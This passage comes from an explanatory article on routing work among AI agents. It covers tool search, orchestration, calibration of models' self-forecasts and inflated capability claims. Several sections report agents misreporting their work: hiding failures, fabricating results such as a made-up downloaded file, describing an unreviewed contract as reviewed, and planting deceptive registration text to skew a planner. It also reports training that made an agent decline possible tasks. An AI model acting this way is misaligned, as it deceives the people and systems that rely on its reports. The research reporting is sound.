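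It is less certain when the pipeline starts to do better than the prompt method. According to the main text, this happens at about 500 tools, but in an appendix the pipeline is 7 to 17 points ahead at sizes between 25 and 5,000. On another benchmark, with 332 tools, the prompt method scored slightly higher (76% to 74%). Based on this evidence, a company with a few dozen agents has little reason to build a search system.

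The prompt method collapsed partly because of the model used, Amazon's small Nova Micro. The full registry didn't fit into its prompt, so the software truncated the alphabetical list, dropping 4,023 of the 7,278 tools. A model with a larger context window could take in every description and would probably keep working at larger registry sizes, but the method would still be expensive. On the full benchmark, it cost $4.48 per thousand queries, against about $0.07 for the pipeline.

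The pipeline's own weakness at scale is retrieval. With 7,278 tools, a correct one reached the short list for about 56% of the queries, and the model then ranked it first about 70% of the time:

0.56 × 0.70 ≈ 0.39

Even a perfect final ranking would therefore have reached only 56% accuracy. This explains why replacing Nova Micro with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 39% to 42%. With 332 tools, where retrieval rarely missed, the same change raised it from 78% to 95%.

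One of the failed searches was for a tool to analyze emotion in phone calls for a Russian telecom company. The right tool was a Russian speech-emotion model, but its name shared no keywords with the query, so BM25 left it off the short list and the system chose a general customer-satisfaction scorer instead.

Enrichment helps most when the original entry is poor. On public registries with good descriptions it made almost no difference, and on one it reduced accuracy by 4.4 points because the added keywords diluted wording that already matched well. Sorathiya and colleagues then stripped the entries for 1,000 tools down to their names. The pipeline ranked the right tool first in 8.5% of cases without enrichment and 34.1% with it. Restoring the first sentence of each publisher's description raised accuracy to 68.5% without enrichment, about twice what a language model's additions achieved from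 names alone.

None of this shows whether agent A is better than agent B. If both describe contract review equally well, they will get about the same model and BM25 scores. Quality is then the term that can separate them, and its value depends on where the trust score comes from. If the operator copied in the claimed success rates, B would get 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 from this term and A 0.270, so B would rank first. With the true rates, A would get 0.264 and B 0.165. On an internal Amazon benchmark of 221 queries, adding quality and intent together improved accuracy by 4.5 points, but accuracy here measures whether the system found the intended agent, not whether that agent did good work.

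### Vague descriptions and knowledge-base-aware orchestration

A search can also fail because an agent's entry leaves out what the user needs. Trombino and colleagues give an example with two agents in an office. One handles "desks, monitors, seating arrangements, meeting rooms, and office spaces". The other solves IT problems, including computer malfunctions and application errors. An employee writes that their badge doesn't work anymore. In many organisations badges belong to office management, but neither description mentions them, and "doesn't work" sounds like a technical fault, so the orchestrator will often send the employee to tech support.

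The publisher could add badges to the description, but the next request may be about parking permits or lockers. Trombino and colleagues argue that listing everything would eventually copy each agent's knowledge, including confidential material, into the orchestrator. They propose leaving the knowledge with the agents and having the orchestrator ask them when the descriptions don't show which one can handle a request.

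Their system first looks in a cache of recent routing decisions and, if it finds a similar question, sends the new one to the same agent. Otherwise a language model reads the descriptions and rates its confidence in each agent. If the top rating passes a threshold, that agent gets the question. If not, the orchestrator sends the question to all the candidates at once. Each agent checks that the orchestrator has permission to ask, searches its own documents and replies "OK" or "KO" (not OK) without revealing what it found. In the badge example, the office agent would find the badge policy and reply "OK". If several agents reply "OK", the system may ask the user to choose.

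A cached decision can become wrong when an agent's documents change, so the system deletes every cached question that is close enough in meaning to the changed topic. It measures closeness by the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and deletes questions whose similarity is at least a threshold θ. For embeddings of length 1, this means deleting every question within a distance of √(2(1 − θ)), which is about 0.32 at θ = 0.95 and 0.77 at θ = 0.70. A lower threshold therefore deletes more decisions that were still correct.

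Trombino and colleagues tested the method with seven agents for departments such as legal, HR and sales. Each agent had its own set of company policies, and there were 140 test questions, 20 for each agent. The agents' descriptions were either short and generic (about 120 characters) or long and drawn from the agent's documents (about 1,000 characters).

| | Short generic descriptions | Long specific descriptions |
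|---|---|---|
| Correct, descriptions only | 43.6% | 68.6% |
| Correct, with queries to the agents | 87.1% | 95.0% |
| Time for the test, descriptions only | 106 s | 97 s |
| Time for the test, with queries to the agents | 567 s | 577 s |

Better descriptions helped a great deal, but asking the agents helped more, even when the descriptions were poor. Asking made the run five to six times as long and more than doubled the input tokens. The test ran without the cache, which should reduce both where similar questions recur. The cache would not help much with many new questions, and asking thousands of agents about each one would be impractical. An orchestrator could use a search such as Amazon's to find fifteen candidates and then ask only those.

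The experiment's conditions also favoured this method. The researchers wrote the questions so that one particular agent's documents held the answer, and the agents reported honestly on what they found. Trombino and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty or hostile agent could misreport its capabilities. An agent that replied "OK" to everything would become a candidate for every uncertain request.

Even honest replies would not show which agent to choose for the supply contract. Agents A, B and C all have some ability to review it, so each could truthfully reply "OK". Trombino and colleagues suggest that an agent could return a confidence score instead. In this case, each agent would estimate how likely it is to find every conflicting clause.

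## Asking the agent: how well models predict their own success

The orchestrator can ask agents A, B and C how likely each is to find every conflicting clause in the forty-page contract. An agent card gives at best one success rate for a whole skill, but an agent's own forecast is for a single task, so it could be 0.90 for a short contract and 0.40 for a long one. Asking takes little time, because the agent only has to read the task and return a number.

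Most experiments study the simpler case of an agent that has nothing to gain from lying, unlike a publisher, who may profit from an inflated answer. Researchers ask a model to forecast its success on a task, run the task and compare the forecast with the result. Errors matter more in a multi-agent system than in a chat with a person. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that another agent uses the forecast automatically, so an error directly affects that agent's decisions.

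### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities of success match the share of tasks it completes. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives a probability of 0.80. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate the tasks the agent will complete from those it will fail. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same distinction in psychology, where discrimination is called metacognitive sensitivity.

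Suppose an agent makes forecasts for n tasks. For task i, let pᵢ be the forecast and yᵢ the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Researchers commonly use four measures:

mean overconfidence = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ over bands of (share of tasks in the band) × |mean forecast − success rate|

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one success and one failure)

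Mean overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so ECE (expected calibration error) groups the forecasts into bands, such as 0.80 to 0.90, and averages the absolute gap between forecast and success rate across the bands. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

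Suppose the orchestrator asks agent B how likely it is to review each of five contracts correctly, and B then gets three of the reviews right. The table compares B's forecasts with the same forecasts lowered by 0.25 and with a forecast of 0.60 for every contract.

| | B's forecasts | Lowered by 0.25 | Always 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 (right) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Contract 2 (right) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
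| Contract 3 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Contract 4 (right) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Contract 5 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Mean overconfidence | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For ECE, contracts 1 to 3 form one band and contracts 4 and 5 another, except in the last column, where all the forecasts are equal and so share a band. For AUROC, pairing each of the three successes with each of the two failures makes six pairs. B gave the success a higher forecast in four pairs, the same forecast in one and a lower forecast in one, so its AUROC is (4 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.75.

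The flat 0.60 is perfectly calibrated on these five contracts, but it doesn't help the orchestrator decide which of them to send to B. B's own forecasts are far too high, but they help somewhat with that decision. Even a very capable model can give confidence scores that barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the questions in a science benchmark correctly, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.509, where 0.5 is chance.

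### Forecasts before the work

The closest match to the orchestrator's question is a forecast that the agent makes before it starts a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) collected such forecasts from Llama, GPT and Claude models of 2024 and 2025, using 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing it later would be a very costly mistake. The model then attempted the problem in a separate session.

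Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Extended reasoning was switched off because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before giving its forecast, so the result may not hold for models that reason before answering.

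Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used larger tasks and three models from late 2025: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software changes that often involve several files. One copy of each model did the work, and a second copy estimated the first's chance of success. For estimates made before the work began, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it.

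The forecasts were too high by 35 percentage points for GPT, 77 for Gemini and 37 for Claude. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Asking several models didn't help. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Models from 2026 are still overconfident. On command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematics. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers later excluded 13, mostly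 because these were already solved or badly posed.

The model's forecasts for the other 87 conjectures averaged 62%, but it settled only nine of them (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its forecasts ranked the conjectures better, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 24% of those it rated at 75% or higher (four of 17) and 7% of the rest (five of 70). The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, but someone with time for only a few of the conjectures would still have been wise to start with those that had the highest forecasts.

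Part of the overconfidence in these studies comes from the choice of tasks. A model that predicts a 70% chance of success on every task is far too confident on tasks it solves a quarter of the time, and slightly underconfident on tasks it solves 80% of the time. The models in *Blind Spots* lowered their forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, where the model gpt-oss-120b stated its confidence along with its answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Its ECE was 0.10 on the easiest of ten difficulty levels and between 0.31 and 0.41 on the hardest five. An agent that forecasts well on short contracts may therefore be badly overconfident on a forty-page one.

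Language models may make these errors partly because they can't run themselves to see what they would do, so they have to guess from a description of the task. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to sort questions by how hard they would find them. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order, against 50% by chance. Reasoning models were better at answering the questions but no better at sorting them.

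### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their own success better as they work on a task. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could use up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after each one. After finishing, only four of the ten were significantly better than after their first step at distinguishing repairs that would succeed from those that would fail. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on repairs that would succeed, but they also slowly gained it on those that would fail.

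Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence. When a second copy of the model reviewed the work in progress, its confidence fell between the first quarter and the third quarter of the run on 97% of tasks for Claude and 71% for GPT. This trend was no more useful for predicting success, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. The difference from Barkan's result may be due to the setup, since Kaddour's team prompted a separate reviewer to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan's models judged their own work.

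Reviews of the finished code were also far too optimistic. GPT predicted 73% success against a true rate of 35%, Gemini 77% against 22%, and Claude 61% against 27%. The table shows the results from before and after the work, including reviews in which the reviewer had to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
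| Overconfidence before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence in the review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence in the review for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC in the review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC in the review for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterward, even though the reviewer had more information. None of the differences is statistically significant. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of Claude's forecasts runs from 0.49 to 0.78, so they could be no better than guessing or quite good at telling successes from failures.

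Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser setting, the forecasting copy gave a 45% chance of success before the work began, citing the risk that the agent would lack the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing tidy code, but the solution failed.

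The newest results come from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in autumn 2026. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents can test their work on the cases they receive, but the final score depends on hidden cases. After each run, the model read its own log and forecast that score.

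All 14 models overestimated their scores, by 13 to 40 points on a 100-point scale and by 21 on average. They forecast a score rather than the chance of success, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures. The researchers also chose hard tasks, rejecting any on which leading agents already did well. The studies therefore show that overconfidence persists, but not whether newer models are better calibrated than older ones.

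The models' main error was overestimating how well their work would carry over to new cases. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. Hidden scores stayed the same even when the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told the agents to validate every change on the visible cases. Similarly, more tests on short contracts wouldn't reveal agent B's weakness on long ones.

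The forecasts were more useful for comparing attempts. For each model and task, the researchers picked the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight. This captured 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought, while picking the attempt with the highest score on the visible cases captured 50%.

### How often agents underrate themselves

Agents sometimes underrate themselves, as agent C does by two points, but large underestimates are much rarer than large overestimates. Across all the models and methods in Kaddour and colleagues' study, 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 0.3, while 62% of those for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. The clearest case of general pessimism came from Claude Opus 4.5, whose forecasts three quarters of the way through its work averaged 17%, compared with a true success rate of 27%.

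The newer models in *OWE-Bench* rarely did better than they expected. Each gave a range meant to contain the hidden score 80% of the time. The score fell inside the range in 55% of runs, below it in 44%, and above it in only about 1%.

Underrating is also harder to notice. If agent C's forecast is too low, the orchestrator passes it over, so there is no result to show that the forecast was wrong. Some attempts to make agents more cautious may make underrating worse. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) adjusted the software around GPT-5.5 to reward it for declining impossible customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an item that wasn't in the order. On 32 new tasks that were possible, its success rate fell from 59% to 28%. It also got no better at declining new impossible ones.

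Chen and colleagues also show why the orchestrator should ask whether a task can be done at all, as well as whether the agent can do it. A missing file or conflicting instructions can make a task impossible for any agent. On a set of such command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 recognised the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases, but it stopped and reported the right reason without making up a result in only 26. An agent may therefore recognise that a task is impossible and still carry on with it.

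### Rescaling from past results

An orchestrator that knows how an agent's earlier forecasts turned out can correct the new ones. Subtracting 0.25 worked in the table, but it would turn a forecast of 0.10 into a negative number. A common method called Platt scaling avoids this:

new forecast = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) converts the probability to log odds, and σ converts the result back into a probability. The orchestrator chooses a and b to fit the agent's past results. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases as the original forecast increases.

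Isotonic regression and Platt scaling can both correct stated confidence very well. In Jiang and colleagues' set of 23,391 answers from gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence averaged 79% but accuracy was 52%. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 on held-out answers, and the Brier score from 0.302 to 0.208. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.721 to 0.720. Similarly, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling reduced four models' Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 but changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003.

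The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If an agent gives 0.90 to a contract it will get wrong and 0.80 to one it will get right, any formula that always turns a higher number into a higher number will leave them in the wrong order. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) gives a short proof of this. Isotonic regression, which fits a staircase, can turn two different forecasts into the same number, and this may move the AUROC slightly in either direction. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, isotonic regression reduced an average of about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, while Platt scaling kept them all.

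If an agent is poor at telling its successes from its failures, rescaling its forecasts will calibrate them but make them nearly the same for every task. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But the reviews' AUROC was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the corrected forecasts can't differ much from the overall success rate of 35%.

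Better discrimination requires new information, which can come from a record of the agent's work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate program on features of an agent's whole run and improved both calibration and discrimination, but that record doesn't exist yet when the orchestrator has to choose an agent. New information can also come from asking models a different question. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models' ratings of the effort a task required and of their own ability usually predicted failure better than their stated confidence did.

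The past results must also come from similar tasks. If an orchestrator fitted its correction to the publisher's tests on short contracts, it would leave B's 0.95 unchanged and still be wrong about the forty-page contract.

### Choosing among agents after rescaling

Rescaling can change which agent the orchestrator picks, even though it can't improve any one agent's discrimination. Suppose A, B and C give their chance of success as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70 for every long contract, the same as their claimed success rates. With enough past results on long contracts, the orchestrator can correct these estimates to about 0.88, 0.55 and 0.72. It then picks A instead of B, and its long-run success rate rises from 55% to 88%.

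This works only if each agent has its own correction. If the orchestrator fitted one formula to all three agents' pooled results, B's 0.95 would still give the highest corrected score, or tie for it. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) found a related effect when it combined scores from different tasks. In 66 of 239 comparisons, the method that ranked better within every task did worse on the combined data. This no longer happened after the scores were rescaled separately for each task.

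The corrected forecasts would make the orchestrator choose A for every contract, including the 12% that A gets wrong. If the agents' mistakes were independent, at least one of the three would succeed on about 98% of contracts:

1 − (0.12 × 0.45 × 0.28) ≈ 0.98

Perfect discrimination could add the 10 points between 88% and 98%. In practice, the gain may be much smaller because agents tend to fail on the same tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, three copies of gpt-oss-120b proposed answers and the system picked the most confident copy's answer. That answer was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a random choice and 54.9% for a perfect one. With a different model, Gemma, the most confident copy did 5.6 points worse than a random choice on one benchmark and 11.2 points worse on another.

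A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a better choice of agent. An agent can get one by recognising which contracts are hard, but that doesn't help choose among A, B and C when all three would be given the same contract. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to predict which answers were correct, and its AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.721 for stated confidence. But it was no better at choosing among the copies, because its most useful input was the number of rounds in the discussion, which was the same for all of them. Recognising a hard contract is still useful for deciding whether to give it to an agent or a lawyer.

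### Asking for flaws first

Another repair is to make the reviewer look for problems before it estimates the chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues prompted the model to find bugs, edge cases and gaps first. On one task, a plausible one-line fix failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer prompted to look for bugs gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

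Overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 points for all three models, but apparently for different reasons. GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, which rescaling could have done more simply. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failures, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. That would mean they got better at telling successes from failures, but with 100 tasks neither improvement is statistically significant.

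The review for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. It also can only be done on finished work, so it can help the orchestrator decide whether to accept agent A's review of the contract, but not whether to give A the contract. An orchestrator could ask agents, before they start, to list the ways they might fail, but Kaddour and colleagues didn't test this.

### Feedback in context

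The orchestrator can show an agent its past results and let it adjust its own forecasts, instead of correcting them itself. Barkan and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model was offered nine programming jobs, one at a time. The model could decline a job or accept it, and each accepted job earned it $1 if its code was correct and lost it $1 if not. All earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt.

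The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average, while one that always predicted its own success correctly would average 50 cents per offer. Each model played 512 rounds of nine offers.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, accepted far fewer offers as the game went on. By the fifth offer, it was accepting about half, and its profits had risen. Its discrimination didn't improve. Its forecasts had been useful from the start, but it had accepted too many offers to benefit from them. GPT-4.1, from 2025, hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Most of the models that learned well were Claude Sonnet models.

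Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% at the ninth offer. Their decisions were roughly consistent with their forecasts, so they lost money mainly because the forecasts were too high. This happened even though the prompt told them that accepting an offer and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. An orchestrator could give similar feedback to A, B and C, but it would have to check whether each one changed its forecasts in response.

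### Training on outcomes

A publisher can also train the model to make better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of a household task in a text game called ALFWorld. At the end of the task, each statement earned a reward based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the model completed the task and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Changing c affects only (c − p)², which is smallest when c = p. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability, which also makes such formulas useful for paying agents.

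The training used several variants of this reward, each with a small extra term to keep the forecasts spread out. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the model learning that success was rare, which rescaling its forecasts could also have corrected for. But the AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control model that learned only to state its confidence in the right format. The share of tasks the model completed stayed at about 20%.

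The model mostly improved at recognising early which tasks it would fail. It didn't clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although there were signs of this in a second game. Early recognition is more useful for assigning work, because the orchestrator needs the forecast before the agent has got far.

It is uncertain how well this would work for the largest current models or for tasks like contract review. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. It trained tool-using agents for both accuracy and calibration, and the improvement carried over from a controlled setting to the live web and to mathematics. But this training requires access to the model's weights and many tasks with known results. An orchestrator that calls A, B and C over a network can't access their weights, so it would depend on their publishers to do the training.

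## What inflated claims do to routing

An orchestrator that knows only the agents' claimed success rates will normally pick the agent with the highest claim. In the running example that is agent B, which claims 0.95 but gets only 55% of such contracts right. A random choice would do better, because the three true rates average about 72%.

| How the orchestrator chooses | Agent | Long-run success rate |
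|---|---|---|
| By highest claim | B | 55% |
| At random | A, B or C | 72% |
| By true success rate | A | 88% |

Choosing by claim is worse than chance whenever the agent with the highest claim is worse than the average of the others. Suppose there are n candidates, the top claimant's true success rate is q, and the others' true rates average m. Then:

success by claim − success at random = (1 − 1/n) × (q − m)

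For B, q is 0.55 and m is 0.80, so choosing by claim does worse than a random choice by ⅔ × 0.25, or about 17 points. If B's true rate were 0.85, choosing by claim would beat a random choice, even though B's claim would still be too high.

Inflation matters only if it changes the ranking. A's claim is two points too high but does no harm. If all three agents added ten points to their true rates, the orchestrator would still pick A. But it picks B over A if B claims anything above A's 0.90, so a claim of 0.91 would do as much damage as 0.95.

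Descriptions can be useful when nobody gains from inflating them. The selector in *The Trinity* chooses among harnesses within one system, so their descriptions presumably weren't written to compete for work. On unseen tasks, random choice scored 46.2 and perfect choice scored 63.6. Choosing by descriptions alone scored 52.4, about a third of the way from random to perfect. Adding capability definitions and summaries of past performance raised the score to 58.3, and adding records of earlier tasks raised it to 61.0.

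Publishers that compete for tasks have a reason to inflate their claims, and they can do it without stating a number. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) describes how text in a worker's registration can shift a planner's assignments. The text can make a worker look broadly applicable or highly reliable, so the planner gives it too many tasks, or make a worker look unreliable, so the planner avoids it.

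### Prakash's simulation

In a simulation from March 2026, Prakash gave ten agents true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven of them claimed scores within 0.02 of the truth. The other three overstated their scores by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above all the honest ones. Prakash compared three ways of choosing an agent, using 100 tasks for each. The quality of each output was the chosen agent's true score plus a little random noise.

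Choosing agents by their claims gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. This follows almost directly from the setup, because the router never picks an honest agent once the dishonest claims are at the top of the list. The 0.55 therefore mostly reflects the low quality that Prakash assigned to the top claimant.

Choosing by claim was worse than random in 10 of the 36 settings Prakash tried, which varied the pool size (5, 10 or 20 agents), the dishonest share (10% to 70%) and the amount of inflation (three sizes). In most of those 10, at least 30% of the agents inflated their scores by about 0.25 or more. Smaller inflation does less damage because an agent that adds 0.10 can only overtake agents that are slightly better than it is, so the winner is usually still above average. Prakash writes in the abstract that the effect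 "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present", which is too strong for a result that appeared in 28% of settings.

Prakash calls the best-performing method "attested" routing, but it used the agents' true quality, which isn't available to any real orchestrator. Its result of 0.95 is therefore an upper limit on what attestation could achieve in this simulation.

Prakash also ran a small test with real models, using Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. Prakash assigned the restricted version the highest claim, 0.95, and gave Sonnet 0.85 and the ordinary Haiku 0.80, so the test doesn't show whether models would inflate their claims on their own. Sonnet graded the answers to ten reasoning tasks, including its own, from 1 to 10. Choosing by claim averaged 8.9 and choosing at random averaged 9.3, a difference of four points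 in total across the ten tasks. Always choosing Sonnet, supposedly the best model, also averaged 9.3, no better than chance.

### Contract review in EAIR

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), mainly from Microsoft and LMU Munich, simulated a purchasing workflow in which one language model plays five roles: an orchestrator, three reviewers and an approval officer. The agents have 12 hours to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. Each reviewer writes its own bid, which includes a rating of its own ability, without seeing the other bids. The orchestrator picks one reviewer, summarises its report and sends the summary to the approval officer.

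The contract has 147 lines and breaks company policy in three places:

- It requires 90 days' notice to prevent renewal, but the policy allows at most 60.
- It caps liability at three months, but the policy requires at least twelve.
- It lets subcontractors process data in any country with "commercially reasonable safeguards". The policy keeps data within the European Economic Area, with narrow exceptions that require written approval.

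The data clause is decisive. It looks ordinary but breaks a policy that only the legal reviewer can access. The other candidates are a commercial reviewer and a general analyst.

No prompt tells an agent to exaggerate, but several create pressure. The orchestrator is told that meeting deadlines is its main performance measure, that someone flagged an earlier missed deadline, and that it has spent 85% of its budget for specialists. It is also told that the general analyst has produced twelve well-reviewed contract summaries, which were not legal reviews. The general analyst has incentives to take on work and act quickly. The legal reviewer's prompt pushes it to bid cautiously, mentioning a backlog and an estimate of several days.

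Ma and colleagues ran the workflow with ten models under eight sets of conditions, three times each, for 240 runs in total. The orchestrator passed over the legal reviewer in 149 runs (62.1%), choosing the general analyst in 57.1% of all runs and the commercial reviewer in 5%. A random choice among the three reviewers would miss the legal one about 67% of the time, so the orchestrators were hardly better than chance at finding it. The share of misrouted runs ranged from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3.

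The choice of reviewer strongly affected whether a review caught the decisive clause. Ma and colleagues report a detection rate of 84.1% for the legal reviewer and 35.4% for the general analyst. These figures seem to be average scores that include half points for partial detection, because only 75 of the 240 runs detected the clause fully.

Most misrouted contracts still didn't get through. In 126 runs, the review fell short of full detection, but the summary contained some warning of risk. In another 33, the warning disappeared, but the process stopped at approval. Only six runs failed at every stage. The approval officer had little help in judging the reviews because the summary template had no field for the reviewer's identity, which reached approval in only nine runs.

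In one run, the general analyst recommended signing without substantively reviewing the contract, and the summary described the contract as reviewed with no open risk. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports similar behaviour in agents that work for other agents. When a task fails, they may hide the failure or claim to have done work they didn't do, for example by reporting a successful download and supplying a made-up file. An orchestrator may therefore receive false reports both before and after it assigns a task.

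### How much of the misrouting came from overclaiming

Ma and colleagues measured each reviewer's ability by having it review the contract alone, with no competition or deadline pressure. To measure overclaiming, they converted each reviewer's self-ratings of low, medium and high to 0.33, 0.66 and 1.00, then subtracted its average score on the three faulty clauses. The commercial reviewer overclaimed the most of the three reviewers, by 0.148 on average, yet it received only 5% of the work. The general analyst received most of the work, and its self-ratings almost matched its measured ability, with an average gap of −0.001.

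The general analyst's rating could still have misled the orchestrator. A rating that is accurate on average across three clauses doesn't show that the analyst lacks the policy for one of them. Agent B's card had a similar problem, because its single success rate didn't show that the tests covered only short contracts. But overclaiming in the usual sense explains little of why the analyst got the job.

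The deadline explains much more. Ma and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time, with 30 runs for each version:

| Change to the setup | Runs that passed over the legal reviewer |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77% |
| No incentive for the general analyst to take on work | 63% |
| One round in which reviewers could revise their bids | 60% |
| A registry of attested abilities | 53% |
| No time pressure on the orchestrator | 20% |

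Removing the time pressure cut misrouting by 56.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 73), and the average score on the decisive clause rose from 0.38 to 0.72. Only the orchestrator's instructions changed. The reviewers' instructions still included a 12-hour deadline, so the orchestrator was choosing differently among bids written under the same instructions. The legal reviewer was able to do the review and had the access it needed, but its bid suggested that it wouldn't be available in time.

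The orchestrators passed over the legal reviewer in more than half the runs, even when they had a registry of attested abilities. Accurate records may therefore be of limited use when an orchestrator's instructions put speed first. But the registry was free text in the prompt, and a rule that excluded unqualified reviewers might have worked better.

Competition had mixed effects. When reviewers could revise their bids, the general analyst used more assertive wording in 12 of 30 runs and less assertive wording in seven. Misrouting fell by 17 points, but the confidence interval includes zero. A single round can't show whether agents would learn to inflate their bids after seeing confident ones win. Ma and colleagues list this as a separate risk but didn't test it.

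The experiment shows that an orchestrator can choose badly even when the winning agent's self-rating is about right. The 62.1% is not an estimate of how often companies' systems misroute work, because the experiment used only one contract and its prompts gave the legal reviewer a slow and hesitant bid.

### The repair in EAIR

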